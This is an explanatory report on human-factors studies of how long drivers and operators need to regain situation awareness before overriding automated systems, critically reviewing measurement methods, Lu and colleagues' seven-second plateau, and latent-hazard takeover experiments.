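# How much time people need to understand a situation before they can override an automated recommendation

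## What situation awareness is and how its timing is measured

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is going on around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The term spread in the 1990s through human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and researchers now apply it to pilots, air traffic controllers, surgeons, drivers and soldiers. It matters for automation because many automated systems depend on a person to correct them. A car that drives itself on the motorway returns control to the driver when it reaches roadworks. A targeting program proposes a target, and an officer decides whether to strike it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode fires unless its crew stops it. In each case a person can override the system by rejecting, stopping or changing what it recommends or is about to do.

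To override an automated recommendation, a person has to see the situation, judge it and act before it is too late. The figures most often quoted for how long this takes range from three to ten seconds. The experiments behind them measured different things, so readers need to know what awareness consists of and how researchers time it to interpret the figures.

### Endsley's three levels

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley proposed the usual definition of situation awareness in 1988. It has three levels, which are perceiving the elements in the surroundings (level 1), comprehending their meaning (level 2), and projecting their status into the near future (level 3). The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) repeats the formal version of this definition.

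A driver in an automated car looks up from reading a phone. A van ahead has its brake lights on, and a motorcycle is visible in the left mirror. Noticing the two vehicles is perception. Comprehension is working out that the van is slowing faster than the car, so the gap is shrinking, and that the motorcycle is in the lane the driver might have swerved into. Projection is expecting the gap to close in about four seconds and the motorcycle to be alongside by then, which makes braking the better choice.

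In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) named attention and working memory as the critical limits on this process. The driver cannot look at the van and the mirror at once, and has to remember the motorcycle while looking at the van. Each extra vehicle adds another glance and another thing to remember, which is much of why awareness takes seconds to build.

### Four durations that share one name

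"How long does the driver need?" can mean at least four things.

The shortest of these times is the time to react. When an automated car needs the driver to take over, it gives a takeover request, usually a sound or a light. The takeover time runs from that signal to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, cites experiments with takeover times of about one second and regards that as too short for situation awareness. Drivers can grab the wheel while they still have a poor idea of the traffic.

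The time to perceive the layout is how long someone must look before they can tell how many vehicles there are and where they are. For the driver with the phone, it ends when they know where both the van and the motorcycle are.

The time to understand and check is longer and varies much more. It includes working out what the layout means and testing any machine recommendation against other evidence. A driver can often check by looking through the windscreen, but an officer who sees a hostile symbol on a screen may have to call another unit or wait for a second sensor, because looking at the symbol for another ten seconds would add no information.

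The last measure is the time until control is steady again. Takeover time ends when the driver takes the wheel, but the driver may then brake too hard or weave in the lane before getting the car under control.

These durations overlap, so they can't be added to get a total time. For example, a driver's hands may move before their eyes reach the mirror. All four durations differ from the time budget, which is the time between the system's request or recommendation and the moment when a response would be too late. The time budget depends on the design and the circumstances, so a five-second budget in a car isn't evidence that five seconds are enough for the driver.

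A figure for "time needed" therefore has to come with the measure and the standard of success. In Lu's experiments, people who watched clips of traffic stopped improving at reporting the number of cars somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. Yet when they saw 9 seconds of a clip in which the car ahead braked to a standstill, they picked a suitable manoeuvre only 75% of the time. Nine seconds was roughly enough for counting cars but too short for choosing a manoeuvre reliably. The standard matters as much as the measure, because a duration that is long enough for the average person is too short for slower people, and a one-in-four error rate that a researcher can publish would be intolerable in a braking system or a weapon. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), on the testing of new systems, notes that no single standard method or metric exists, even though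 "situational awareness" is a common requirement for the systems under test.

### How researchers measure awareness

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions. The driver might have to say how many vehicles are nearby (perception), which of them is getting closer (comprehension) and which will be alongside in five seconds (projection). The experimenter marks each answer right or wrong by checking it against the simulator's data.

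Scene reconstruction is similar to SAGAT, but participants recreate the scene on a map instead of answering questions. In one of Lu's experiments, 34 participants watched traffic clips lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then placed cars on a top-down view of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Lu could then score the number of cars, their positions and their speeds separately. By varying the clip length, an experimenter can measure how long awareness takes to develop and look for saturation, the point after which more time brings little or no gain on a given measure.

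Both methods depend on memory. In *Situation awareness based on eye movements in relation to the task environment*, de Winter, Eisma and colleagues (2018) list six problems with freezing a task, two of which matter most for timing. The first is that people forget while they answer. In an earlier experiment on driving scenes, participants lost information over the 14 seconds they took to give a full report. The second is that a freeze gives only one reading every few minutes, so it misses how awareness changes from second to second in between. Reconstruction curves are also ambiguous, because scores that level off after a certain viewing time may mean that participants have taken in the whole scene or only that they have filled their memory.

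SAGAT's defenders reply that its scores predict how well people do the task, which would be unlikely if the scores measured only memory. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) pooled 243 studies. When experimenters used SAGAT as Endsley intended, it detected an expected difference in awareness in 94% of cases, compared with 64% for a rival technique that asks people questions while the task continues. The National Academies cite the same analysis when they state that awareness predicted performance in 47 studies.

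Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined the papers behind Endsley's figures on how strongly situation awareness predicts performance. Endsley had given a paper the full score for prediction if at least one of its results was statistically significant, and had averaged only the significant or nearly significant results. Her averages gave a correlation of about 0.46 between awareness and performance, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. Including all 241 reported results lowered the correlation to 0.29. Bakdash and five co-authors (2021) then collected 678 results from 77 papers and found a correlation of 0.26, with a plausible range for single results from −0.15 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in measured awareness account for about 7% of the differences in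 performance.

Only a weaker version of the reply holds. SAGAT measures something real, and *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of fourteen earlier reviews, still ranks it as the best-validated technique. But the review also notes that all its evidence in favour of SAGAT comes from Endsley's own reviews. A person who scores well on a freeze test may still make a poor decision, so a saturation point on such a test is weak evidence about how long a good override takes.

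Eye tracking avoids both the interruption and the memory test. De Winter and colleagues had 86 students watch six dials and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a line, then draw the pointers from memory when the screen went blank. The memory scores were barely better than guessing (58% against 50%) and correlated only weakly with performance (0.20). Performance correlated much more strongly (0.78) with how often students were looking at the right dial at the right moment. The task put SAGAT at a slight disadvantage, because the pointers moved at random, leaving no meaning to remember, and because looking at a dial was very nearly the task itself.

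The same data also show the limit of eye tracking, because students missed 39% of the crossings on dials they were looking at. Traffic researchers know this problem from crashes in which the driver looked at the other vehicle but failed to see it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* points out that eye tracking captures only level 1. A gaze record can show that the driver's eyes reached the motorcycle, but not that the driver understood what the motorcycle ruled out. Mumaw and Billman raise similar doubts about pilots in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*.

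The remaining method is to infer awareness from behaviour, such as how early a driver brakes. It requires no questions or cameras, and most of the takeover literature depends on it. de Winter and colleagues object that the method is circular, because awareness is supposed to predict performance and can't do so if it is defined by performance. A driver may also brake early out of habit, or brake late after understanding the situation and judging that there was time.

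### Why a watcher starts from less

A person supervising a machine starts with less knowledge of the situation than a person doing the task. When a van brakes, someone who has been driving for ten minutes already knows about a nearby motorcycle because driving required checking the mirrors, while someone who has been a passenger has to find it first. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Lu lists its parts as complacency, loss of skill, too little mental work followed by too much, and loss of situation awareness, and adds that people are poor at staying vigilant for long periods. The supervisor also has to keep track of what the machine is doing and what it cannot handle.

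*Is drivers' situation awareness influenced by a highly automated driving scenario?* (Merat and Jamson, 2009) reports an early experiment in which 39 people drove nearly the same simulated route twice, once by hand and once with the car steering and keeping its distance. Three times on each drive, the car in front braked hard for something a driver could see coming about three seconds earlier, such as a traffic light turning amber. People braked on average 0.4 seconds after the lead car when driving by hand and 1.89 seconds after it with the automation on. They also came closer to hitting it with the automation on, as the shortest time to contact fell from 1.82 to 1.44 seconds.

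Lost awareness accounts for only part of that second and a half. The drivers had their feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, as the experimenters had asked. They also knew that the car could brake gently by itself and would sound an alarm when that was not enough. At the traffic light, 20 of the 39 waited for the alarm, and almost all did when a car pulled out of a side road. Merat and Jamson suggest that excessive trust played a part. However, the experimenters had told the drivers to watch the road and had not given them a phone.

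### Approval and veto

How much a shortage of time matters depends on what the system does when time runs out. Some systems act only if a person approves, while others act unless a person vetoes the action. Suppose the automated car is set to overtake the van, and the driver is still looking for the motorcycle when the time to respond runs out. If the car needs approval, it stays behind the van. If it only announces the manoeuvre and offers a cancel button, it changes lanes while the driver is still working out where the motorcycle is.

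A person whose approval is required can protect against their own ignorance by doing nothing, but a person with a veto has to find the error before the deadline, or their silence counts as consent. If the action is an attack and time runs out, the target the machine selected is spared under approval, rightly or wrongly, and killed under a veto. Doing nothing is not always safe, because a ship's crew may still be deliberating when a real missile arrives. That fear is the usual argument for the veto.

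A takeover request differs from both of these because the car is about to stop driving itself. When the time budget expires, there may be nobody in control unless the designers have built in a fallback such as an automatic stop. Applying results from takeover experiments to weapons requires accounting for this difference.

Requiring a person's approval gives less protection if that person approves without checking. People may do this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A hurried officer who approves each recommendation because the last twenty were right provides little more protection than a veto that nobody uses. The officer may spend almost no time checking, even when the procedure allows plenty.

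The National Academies use the term "on the loop" for oversight of systems that run too fast, or handle too much data, for anyone to manage by hand. Nobody expects the person overseeing such a system to step in before an error occurs, but they may be able to switch it off or change its behaviour afterwards. A veto also lets a person prevent only the next mistake, at best, if it allows less time than they need to understand the situation and check the recommendation.

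## How much viewing time drivers need to know the traffic around them

How soon a driver can use a veto depends on how quickly they learn what traffic is around them. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, timed this in the scene-reconstruction experiment introduced above. The often-quoted figure of seven seconds comes from this experiment, and a figure of three seconds from the pilot study before it. People arguing about minimum decision times for weapons have since used both figures.

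### Rebuilding a motorway from memory

The 34 participants came from an engineering university, held driving licences and were aged 20 to 31. Each watched 24 animated clips on a monitor, showing the view from a car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, including its three mirrors. The car travelled at about 100 km/h with four or six other cars around it, which all kept to their lanes and held a constant speed. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The lengths came in random order, so participants could not tell how long each one would last.

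Participants rebuilt the scene by placing one to eight cars, with no time limit. They then rated how difficult the task was and whether the clip was long enough, and the program showed them the correct layout beside their own.

To score a layout, Lu and colleagues matched the placed cars to real ones with a program that tried every possible pairing and kept the one with the smallest total distance between placed and real cars. They scored the number of cars, the distances and the relative speeds. They also joined the cars into an outline and compared its shape with that of the real traffic. This comparison tests whether someone has grasped the general arrangement even if the exact distances are wrong.

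Some scenes are harder to remember than others, which could distort a comparison between short and long clips. Lu and colleagues therefore showed two groups of participants the same 24 endings, but started each scene at a different moment for each group. Participants who saw the longer version of a scene had a better average count in 21 of the 24 scenes, better distance estimates in 20 and better speed estimates in 23. More viewing time clearly helped, but it is much less clear at what point it stopped helping.

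### Lanes, numbers, distances and speeds

Lu and colleagues concluded that drivers' knowledge of lane position stopped improving after 3 seconds of viewing, their knowledge of the number of cars after about 7 seconds, and their knowledge of the distances after about 12. Knowledge of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip in the experiment.

They explain the early result for lanes by noting that someone who has spotted a car only has to remember whether it was on the left, in the middle or on the right. But even this result depends on the scoring. In *A Method for Determining How Much Time People Need to Understand Traffic*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Coster (2015) scored the share of cars placed in the wrong lane and found fewer such errors after 20 seconds than after 3.

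Coster calculated that with six cars on the road, people's counts were off by an average of 19% after one second of viewing, or slightly more than one car. After 20 seconds they were off by 6%, or one car in every three clips. With four cars, the error fell from 14% to 1%.

Speeds were much harder to judge. After one second, people misjudged the relative speed of 65% of the cars they had placed when there were four on the road, and 61% when there were six. Someone choosing at random between "slower", "equal" and "faster" would be wrong 67% of the time, so people learned almost nothing about speed from a one-second look. After 20 seconds, they got 21% wrong with four cars and 33% wrong with six.

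### Why relative speed takes longer

Drivers can see where a car is in a single glance, but to judge its speed they have to find it, keep watching it or look back at it, and notice whether the gap has grown or shrunk. Doing this for six cars across three mirrors and a windscreen takes many glances. Lu and colleagues suggest that people use the first few seconds to locate the cars, and only then have time to follow them.

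The eye-tracking data fit this account. Between about 2 and 4 seconds into a clip, participants divided their gaze roughly equally between the road ahead and the mirrors. From about 7 seconds, they looked more at the road and glanced at the mirrors less often. These data support the order of events but don't prove it, because the tracker gave usable data for only 21 of the 34 people and could not tell which car someone was looking at.

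The small differences in speed between the cars in the clips also made the task slow. The other cars were at most 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's own, and some differed by only 4.5 km/h. If a car 60 metres ahead is 4.5 km/h slower, the gap is still about 56 metres after three seconds, a change that is hard to see. The gap takes 20 seconds to shrink to 35 metres. A driver would reach a stationary car 60 metres ahead in just over two seconds, and would notice the gap closing much sooner. The 20-second figure therefore applies to small differences in speed among several cars, many of which a real driver could safely ignore.

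Even so, speed is the part of the test most relevant to projection, because a driver who doesn't know how fast a vehicle is approaching cannot tell whether its lane will be free in four seconds.

### The seven-second plateau

The claim that drivers need about seven seconds is based mainly on car counts. Lu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the counts after 7 and after 20 seconds, and said the effect of viewing time appeared to have leveled off. Whether the result supports that conclusion depends on how they tested the difference.

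Six clip lengths can be paired in 15 ways. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time (p < 0.05). But someone who runs 15 such tests has a good chance of finding at least one difference that isn't real. Lu and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which lowered it to 0.0033 (0.05/15). This precaution makes sense for showing that people improved, but it weakens evidence that they stopped improving, because a stricter threshold makes it easier to find "no significant difference".

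The size of the difference is more informative. Lu and colleagues report it as dz, the average improvement between two clip lengths divided by how much that improvement varied from person to person (its standard deviation). A dz of 0 means no improvement on average. If the improvements follow a bell curve, a dz of 0.5 means about 69% of people did better with the longer clip. The table gives dz for the four scores. A positive value means fewer errors with more time.

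| Score | 1 to 3 s | 3 to 7 s | 7 to 12 s | 12 to 20 s | 7 to 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.07 | 0.54 |
| Distances | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.58 | −0.19 | 0.36 |
| Relative speeds | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| Shape of the layout | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.04 |

For the number of cars, dz between 7 and 20 seconds was 0.54. Lu and colleagues had usable layouts from 32 people, and the test statistic is dz multiplied by the square root of the number of people:

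t = 0.54 × √32 ≈ 3.05, which gives p ≈ 0.005.

If 7 and 20 seconds were equally good, a difference this large would turn up in about one in 200 experiments. The difference narrowly missed the threshold of 0.0033, but it is, if anything, evidence of further improvement. Coster had compared the same two clip lengths using a different test and a threshold of 0.01, and got p = 0.010. In the Delft group's follow-up, *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) used a threshold of 0.005 and calculated that, with 32 people, an effect size (dz) of 0.535 is enough to pass it. By that standard, the 2017 counts improved after seven seconds.

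The comparison between 7 and 12 seconds is even harder to reconcile with a plateau at seven. Its dz of 0.59 gives a p of about 0.002, which passes even the strict threshold. The counts barely improved between 3 and 7 seconds, though. If they level off anywhere in these data, they do so at about nine seconds, since the dz between 9 and 20 seconds was only 0.09.

A flat stretch in the scores is weak evidence of a plateau. Relative speed scores hardly changed between 3 and 9 seconds (dz = 0.19) but improved a great deal with longer clips. If the longest clip had lasted 9 seconds, the scores would have seemed to level off at 3 seconds.

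The best support for the seven-second figure is that the shape of the layout improved between 3 and 7 seconds and hardly at all afterwards. With only 32 people, the true effect size (dz) for the change between 7 and 20 seconds could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4, but the data show no sign of a further gain.

The later improvement in counting was also small in practical terms. With six cars on the road, drivers correctly counted about one extra car in every six clips. A designer might reasonably decide that this isn't worth another five seconds of viewing. But that decision depends on how much error is acceptable, and the researcher has to set that limit beforehand and then show that the remaining gain is below it.

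A score can also level off because it has no room left to improve. With four cars, the counting error had fallen to 1% at 20 seconds. Participants also saw the correct count after every clip, and it was always four or six, so an attentive person could have learned to choose between the two. Coster warned that scores close to zero error might make performance appear saturated, and left the question of whether a saturation level exists to further research.

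These doubts had largely disappeared by 2020, when Lu and colleagues summarised the 2017 result by writing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain situation awareness. The participants in the 2017 experiment were not distracted; they looked at a crosshair for five seconds before each clip and knew exactly what they would have to remember. Lu and colleagues were more careful in the 2017 paper, where they rejected any general recommendation for how early a car should warn its driver and wrote that the time needed depends strongly on how complex the traffic is.

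### Where the three-second minimum comes from

Before the main experiment, Coster ran a pilot to help choose the clip lengths. Seven people watched animated traffic and pressed the space bar once they had assessed the situation well enough to feel safe taking over. Lu and colleagues report that 12 seconds was generally enough and that the overall minimum was 3 seconds.

Three seconds was therefore the fastest response in a group of seven, which does not show that it is enough time for most people. The figure for the group as a whole was four times as long.

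The pilot also measured when people felt ready, which may differ from when they knew enough. In the main experiment, participants who said they had had enough time were not significantly more accurate than those who said they hadn't. Their sense of having had enough time also kept growing with viewing times up to 20 seconds, well after their counts had stopped improving. People are poor judges of when they have seen enough, at least on this task, so a minimum viewing time based on their own judgement is unreliable too.

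### A curve for growing awareness

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, turned the same data into an equation. It describes a driver who has been doing something else and starts looking at the traffic when a warning sounds:

S(t) = A · (M/R) · (1 − e^(−B · (M/R) · t))

S is the driver's awareness t seconds after the warning. M is the most visual effort the driver can make, and R is the effort the scene requires. A and B are constants that the modeller fits to data. In the model, awareness starts at zero, rises quickly and then levels off towards a ceiling of A · (M/R). Heavier traffic increases R, which slows the rise and lowers the ceiling.

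To check the model, Lu and colleagues fitted curves of this type to the counting errors from the clip experiment, expressed as a fraction of the true number of cars:

With four cars: error = 0.018 + 0.261 · e^(−0.824t)

With six cars: error = 0.072 + 0.148 · e^(−0.328t)

The first number in each line is the error that remains however long the person looks, about 2% with four cars and 7% with six. The number in the exponent sets how fast the error falls. It completes 95% of its fall in 3.6 seconds with four cars and 9.1 seconds with six. Two more cars make the time two and a half times as long, and this is a stronger argument against a single figure of seven seconds than any dispute over significance. On these curves, seven seconds is nearly twice what the driver needs with four cars and too short with six.

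The fit is much weaker evidence that a ceiling exists, because an exponential curve of this kind levels off whatever data it is fitted to. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a power law, which keeps improving by smaller and smaller amounts, might describe the data better. With six cars, people who watched for 20 seconds had an error of 6%, slightly lower than the 7% at which the fitted curve levels off.

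M/R appears twice in the equation, so traffic that slows learning by a factor of two and a half should also lower the ceiling by that factor. The fit did not test this, because Lu and colleagues fitted the learning speed and the ceiling separately for each level of traffic. If awareness means the share of cars counted correctly, the two fitted ceilings are about 98% and 93%, a much smaller difference than the equation implies. Lu and colleagues say the model needs further verification before anyone uses it to set time budgets.

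### What the clips left out

Lu and colleagues (2017) list several reasons why drivers may need more time on real roads than their study found. Engineering students tend to have above-average spatial skills. Participants were alert, had no phone or book to put down and knew their memory would be tested. The traffic was simple, with no curves, lane changes or braking. All 24 clips showed the same kind of road, and the monitor covered only a small part of what a driver would see.

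Other features may have made the task slower than driving. Participants had to treat every car as equally important, whereas a driver can often ignore a car far behind. They also had to convert the windscreen view into a map and operate sliders while trying to remember the scene. It is hard to say how much these effects cancel out.

A more basic limit is that the experiment mostly measured perception. Participants did not have to work out what the traffic meant for them, choose a manoeuvre or carry it out. They had nothing to decide, because no car in the clips was ever in the way.

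### A stationary car ahead

The 2020 follow-up added a hazard, and participants had to decide how to respond to it. Lu and colleagues kept 32 of 40 participants, again mostly male students in their twenties, after excluding people who had no licence, had barely driven or had misunderstood the task. In 12 clips the traffic flowed normally. In another 16, lasting 1, 3, 6 or 9 seconds, the car ahead braked hard and stood still for the final second. These clips ended about 20 metres before the crash, too late for braking to prevent it. Depending on which neighbouring lanes were blocked, the right answer was to steer left, steer right, steer either way, or brake and collide at lower speed.

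Participants had five seconds to choose one of these manoeuvres or "no need to take over". They then rated the danger and rebuilt the scene in a top-down view, as in the earlier experiment.

In clips of three seconds or more, people decided correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard and 75–80% of the time when there was one. Decisions about hazards improved little with longer clips. Lu and colleagues think this is because the cars that blocked the escape routes only reached their critical positions near the end of the clip. If so, drivers who watched for nine seconds had no more time with the important information than those who watched for three.

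Of the 110 wrong answers in the hazard clips, 76 were the cautious choice to brake when there was a free lane to steer into. Lu and colleagues call this ineffective but reasonable, since braking at least softens the impact. In another 18 cases people saw no need to take over, and in 16 they steered towards a lane with a car in it. Counting only the dangerous errors would therefore give a much lower error rate than one in four or five.

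The hazard had little effect on how well people rebuilt the scene, except in the one-second clips. In those clips it drew their eyes forward, and by the end only 10% were looking at the rear-view mirror, compared with 48% when the road was clear. Lu and colleagues compare this to crime witnesses who stare at the weapon and cannot describe the rest of the scene.

The follow-up, which partly tests the earlier plateaus, does not reproduce them neatly. Without a hazard, people's counts improved little after three seconds, but with a hazard they still improved significantly between three and nine seconds. Accuracy on distance hardly improved after three seconds in either case, although in 2017 it had improved up to 12 seconds. Lu and colleagues compared clip lengths only up to nine seconds in the follow-up, and the 2017 speed scores show that a flat stretch of that length can be misleading.

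The most important result for overrides is that awareness and decisions were only weakly related. Across the 32 participants, the correlation with correct decisions was 0.01 for counting errors and −0.07 for distance errors, so people who knew better how many cars there were, or where, did not choose better. Only errors in relative speed showed a noticeable relation, at −0.43, meaning that people who misjudged speeds more often also tended to choose worse. With so few participants, the true value could lie anywhere between about −0.1 and −0.7, and the result falls short of the study's significance threshold. Drivers supposedly need seven seconds to learn the number and positions of the cars, but their knowledge of relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds in the earlier experiment.

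One explanation is that most of the cars didn't matter. A car 70 metres behind counts as much in the score as one directly alongside, but only the car alongside can block an escape. Lu and colleagues therefore checked whether people remembered the cars that mattered. When a car blocked the left lane and participants correctly steered right, they left that car out of the rebuilt scene 31% of the time. Participants who wrongly braked in the same clips left it out 26% of the time.

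Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have acted on instinct, followed a habit such as always overtaking on the same side, or noticed the car without being sure where to place it. Participants may also have forgotten details, because they rebuilt the scene after making the decision and rating the danger, for which they had up to 15 seconds. If people can choose correctly using knowledge they cannot report afterwards, rebuilding tests may overestimate as well as underestimate how long they need before they act.

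Because of the decision errors, Lu and colleagues recommend using emergency braking, evasive steering or lane-change assistance to automate the choice of manoeuvre where possible, so that drivers don't have to make it under time pressure.

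## How long drivers need before they anticipate hidden hazards

In the 2020 follow-up, anyone who looked ahead could see the stationary car, but many dangers on ordinary roads are harder to spot. For example, a lorry parked just before a pedestrian crossing may hide someone who is about to walk out. Traffic researchers call this a latent hazard, a situation where a danger could develop but has not done so yet.

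*An empirical exploration of the impact of transition of control* (Vlakveld, Vissers and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of latent hazard. In an overt one, the driver can see another road user who might start to behave dangerously, such as a pedestrian who may run across the road to catch a bus. In a covert one, something blocks the driver's view of a place where another road user may be.

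Anticipating a latent hazard takes all three of Endsley's levels. The driver has to see the lorry and the crossing, understand that the lorry hides part of the crossing, and expect that a pedestrian could step out. A scene-reconstruction test would miss most of this, because a person could place the lorry correctly without thinking of the pedestrian.

### Eight seconds to match a manual driver

Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, measured how much warning drivers need before they anticipate such hazards. Some people drove a simulator by hand throughout. For the others, the car drove itself for more than a minute while they did a task inside it, and they were told not to look at the road. A tone then signaled them to take over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before the latent hazard. An eye tracker recorded where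 drivers looked.

The manual drivers detected nearly 40% more hazards than the drivers with four seconds' warning. Drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to anticipate the hazards as well as manual drivers did.

This is a stricter test of regaining awareness than Lu's traffic clips, because these drivers had not seen the road for a minute and had to resume driving.

The eight-second figure is imprecise because Samuel and colleagues tested no warning times between six and eight seconds. The shortest sufficient warning could lie anywhere in that range. Their drivers were also young, and age matters a good deal for this task.

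### Most hazards missed at six seconds

Vlakveld led another simulator study, published in 2018, in which 50 people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself. The trip lasted about 45 minutes and included eight latent hazards, none of which turned into a real danger. As the car approached each one, a takeover request gave the driver either four or six seconds before they had to drive manually.

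Drivers with four seconds looked at an average of 29% of the eight hazards, and drivers with six seconds looked at 47%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), so the two extra seconds helped. But even with six seconds, the average driver failed to look at more than half of the places where someone might have appeared.

Drivers given the same amount of time also differed widely. In the six-second group, the standard deviation was about 18 percentage points. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about one driver in six in that group scored no higher than the average driver given four seconds.

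Both groups used the automation, so the study did not measure how many of these hazards manual drivers would look at. Its findings are therefore consistent with the eight-second result but do not confirm it.

### An apparent recovery within four seconds

The 2015 experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues seems to point to a shorter time. They showed 90 experienced drivers 13 animated traffic clips, each with one latent hazard. In about half of the clips, a screen of words covered the road for five seconds, and the drivers had to read them aloud. The clip then resumed five seconds further on, either 2, 4 or 6 seconds before the hazard could first have become a real danger. The drivers pressed a key whenever they thought a hazard might develop.

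| Time between interruption and hazard | People | Looked at hazard, no interruption | Looked at hazard, after interruption | Pressed key, no interruption | Pressed key, after interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 48 | 59.5% | 47.2% | 35.4% | 24.3% |
| 4 s | 22 | 62.1% | 59.1% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| 6 s | 20 | 69.2% | 51.7% | 35.0% | 25.0% |

Only the two-second group did significantly worse after an interruption, and Vlakveld and colleagues concluded that scanning seemed to recover within four seconds. This is hard to accept because the share of hazards that the six-second group looked at fell by 17.5 percentage points, more than the 12.3-point drop in the two-second group. The six-second group's drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.088), but with only 20 people the test could easily have missed a real effect.

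Vlakveld and colleagues suggest that people first went back to routine scanning, based on what they remembered from before the interruption. On this account, people realised a little later that something had changed and switched to a deliberate search, which is more prone to error. The team says this explanation needs more research, and also mentions the small sample and the higher share of women in the six-second group. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation. If the result was due to chance, the case for recovery within four seconds depends mainly on one group of 22 people.

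The interruption was also mild, since it lasted five seconds and participants had been watching the road until it began. In one clip, a moped was visible at the start and later ended up just in front of a van, where it might suddenly cross the road and force the van to brake. Someone who had been watching could remember the moped, but a driver who had been reading a phone for the past minute would never have seen it. If the van blocked the view, giving that driver more time to look would not reveal the moped.

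### What a glance proves

All of these detection rates are based on where people looked. A glance at the edge of the parked lorry suggests that the driver wondered what was behind it, but the driver may just as well have looked there because the lorry was large or brightly coloured, or while scanning the whole road.

Covert hazards make the second explanation less likely. Nothing is visible at the spot where a pedestrian might emerge, so a driver who looks there probably has a reason. Vlakveld and colleagues used mostly covert hazards in their clips partly for this reason, and they ignored any gaze of 200 milliseconds or less as too short for recognising a hazard. Because they still did not treat a glance as proof, they added the key and asked participants after each clip what they had hoped would not happen.

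The three measures agreed poorly. Without an interruption, people looked at 60–69% of the hazards but pressed the key for only about 35%. The number of hazards a person looked at had a correlation of 0.15 with the number they marked with the key and 0.18 with the number they recalled afterwards, neither statistically significant. Recall did not drop significantly after an interruption in any of the three groups.

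Vlakveld and colleagues think people may check many hazards without being aware of it and don't consider them risky enough to press a key. This is plausible because experienced drivers do much of their scanning out of habit. But the data fit equally well with some glances being unrelated to the hazard. Recall is also an imperfect measure because people quickly forget a danger that never arrived and may think of one only when asked.

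Counting glances may also miss some anticipation, because a driver could notice the lorry out of the corner of an eye and slow down without looking directly at the crossing. It matters more for safety that a driver who looks at the right spot may still not brake in time if someone steps out. Nobody stepped out in Vlakveld's two experiments, so they show whether people looked but not whether they would have avoided a crash.

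### How much experience helps

The eight-second figure comes from drivers aged 18 to 22, as Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) note in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness*. Drivers under 25 have more than their share of crashes, and research suggests this is partly because they search poorly for hidden hazards. Kahana-Levy (2019) cites five earlier studies in which experienced drivers anticipated hazards such as a pedestrian behind a parked car much sooner than young, inexperienced drivers did.

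Wright and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with middle-aged drivers, again with 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds' warning and a group that drove by hand. In *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (2016), they report that the middle-aged drivers anticipated more hazards overall and needed less time than the younger ones to anticipate them as well as people driving by hand. By this standard, eight seconds is too long an estimate for some drivers. The middle-aged drivers were also more experienced, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effects of age and experience, but experience is the more likely cause.

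Psychologists attribute experienced drivers' advantage to schemata, mental patterns that link a familiar scene to what usually happens next. A driver who has passed hundreds of buses at bus stops expects passengers to cross in front of the bus and does not have to work this out. Vlakveld and colleagues suggest that a driver who has been doing something else must first reactivate the right patterns, which would explain why even experienced drivers need some time.

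Even experienced drivers failed to look at 31–40% of the hazards in the uninterrupted 2015 clips, although they had held a licence for more than five years and drove at least 10,000 km a year. The middle-aged drivers in Wright's study gained their experience by driving. People who let the car do most of the driving will get less of this practice, so their advantage over beginners may shrink.

### Alerts that say where to look

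A tone tells the driver to take over but gives no clue about what to look for. An alert with more information could save part of the search, and one experiment tested this with young drivers who had about four seconds before a latent hazard. It compared four spoken or audible alerts:

- a general alert
- an alert describing the risky feature of the road and where it was
- an alert naming the threat and what the driver should do
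- an alert combining the road feature with the threat

Drivers who heard about the road feature detected almost 40% more hazards than those who heard the general alert or the one naming the threat. The combined alert worked no better than the road feature alert alone. Describing the road probably helped more because the description included a location. A driver who hears about a hidden crossing on the right can look there at once, while one who hears only that a pedestrian may appear still has to find out where.

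The gain is about as large as the difference Samuel and colleagues found between manual driving and a four-second warning. If the two results can be combined, a good alert could make up for most of the missing four seconds. That is uncertain because the alert experiment had no manual-driving group for comparison; all four groups used automation.

Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control*, gave drivers even more help. Their 21 participants, aged 20.6 on average, played solitaire, read on a tablet, held a mock phone call or did nothing while the car drove itself. Six seconds before a hazard, a voice told them to take over and a screen showed a picture of the hazard. Drivers then looked at 92–96% of the hazards, and those who had been busy did not differ significantly from those who had not. Yet the solitaire players had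 looked away from the road for an average of 51 seconds, compared with 12 seconds for drivers without a task.

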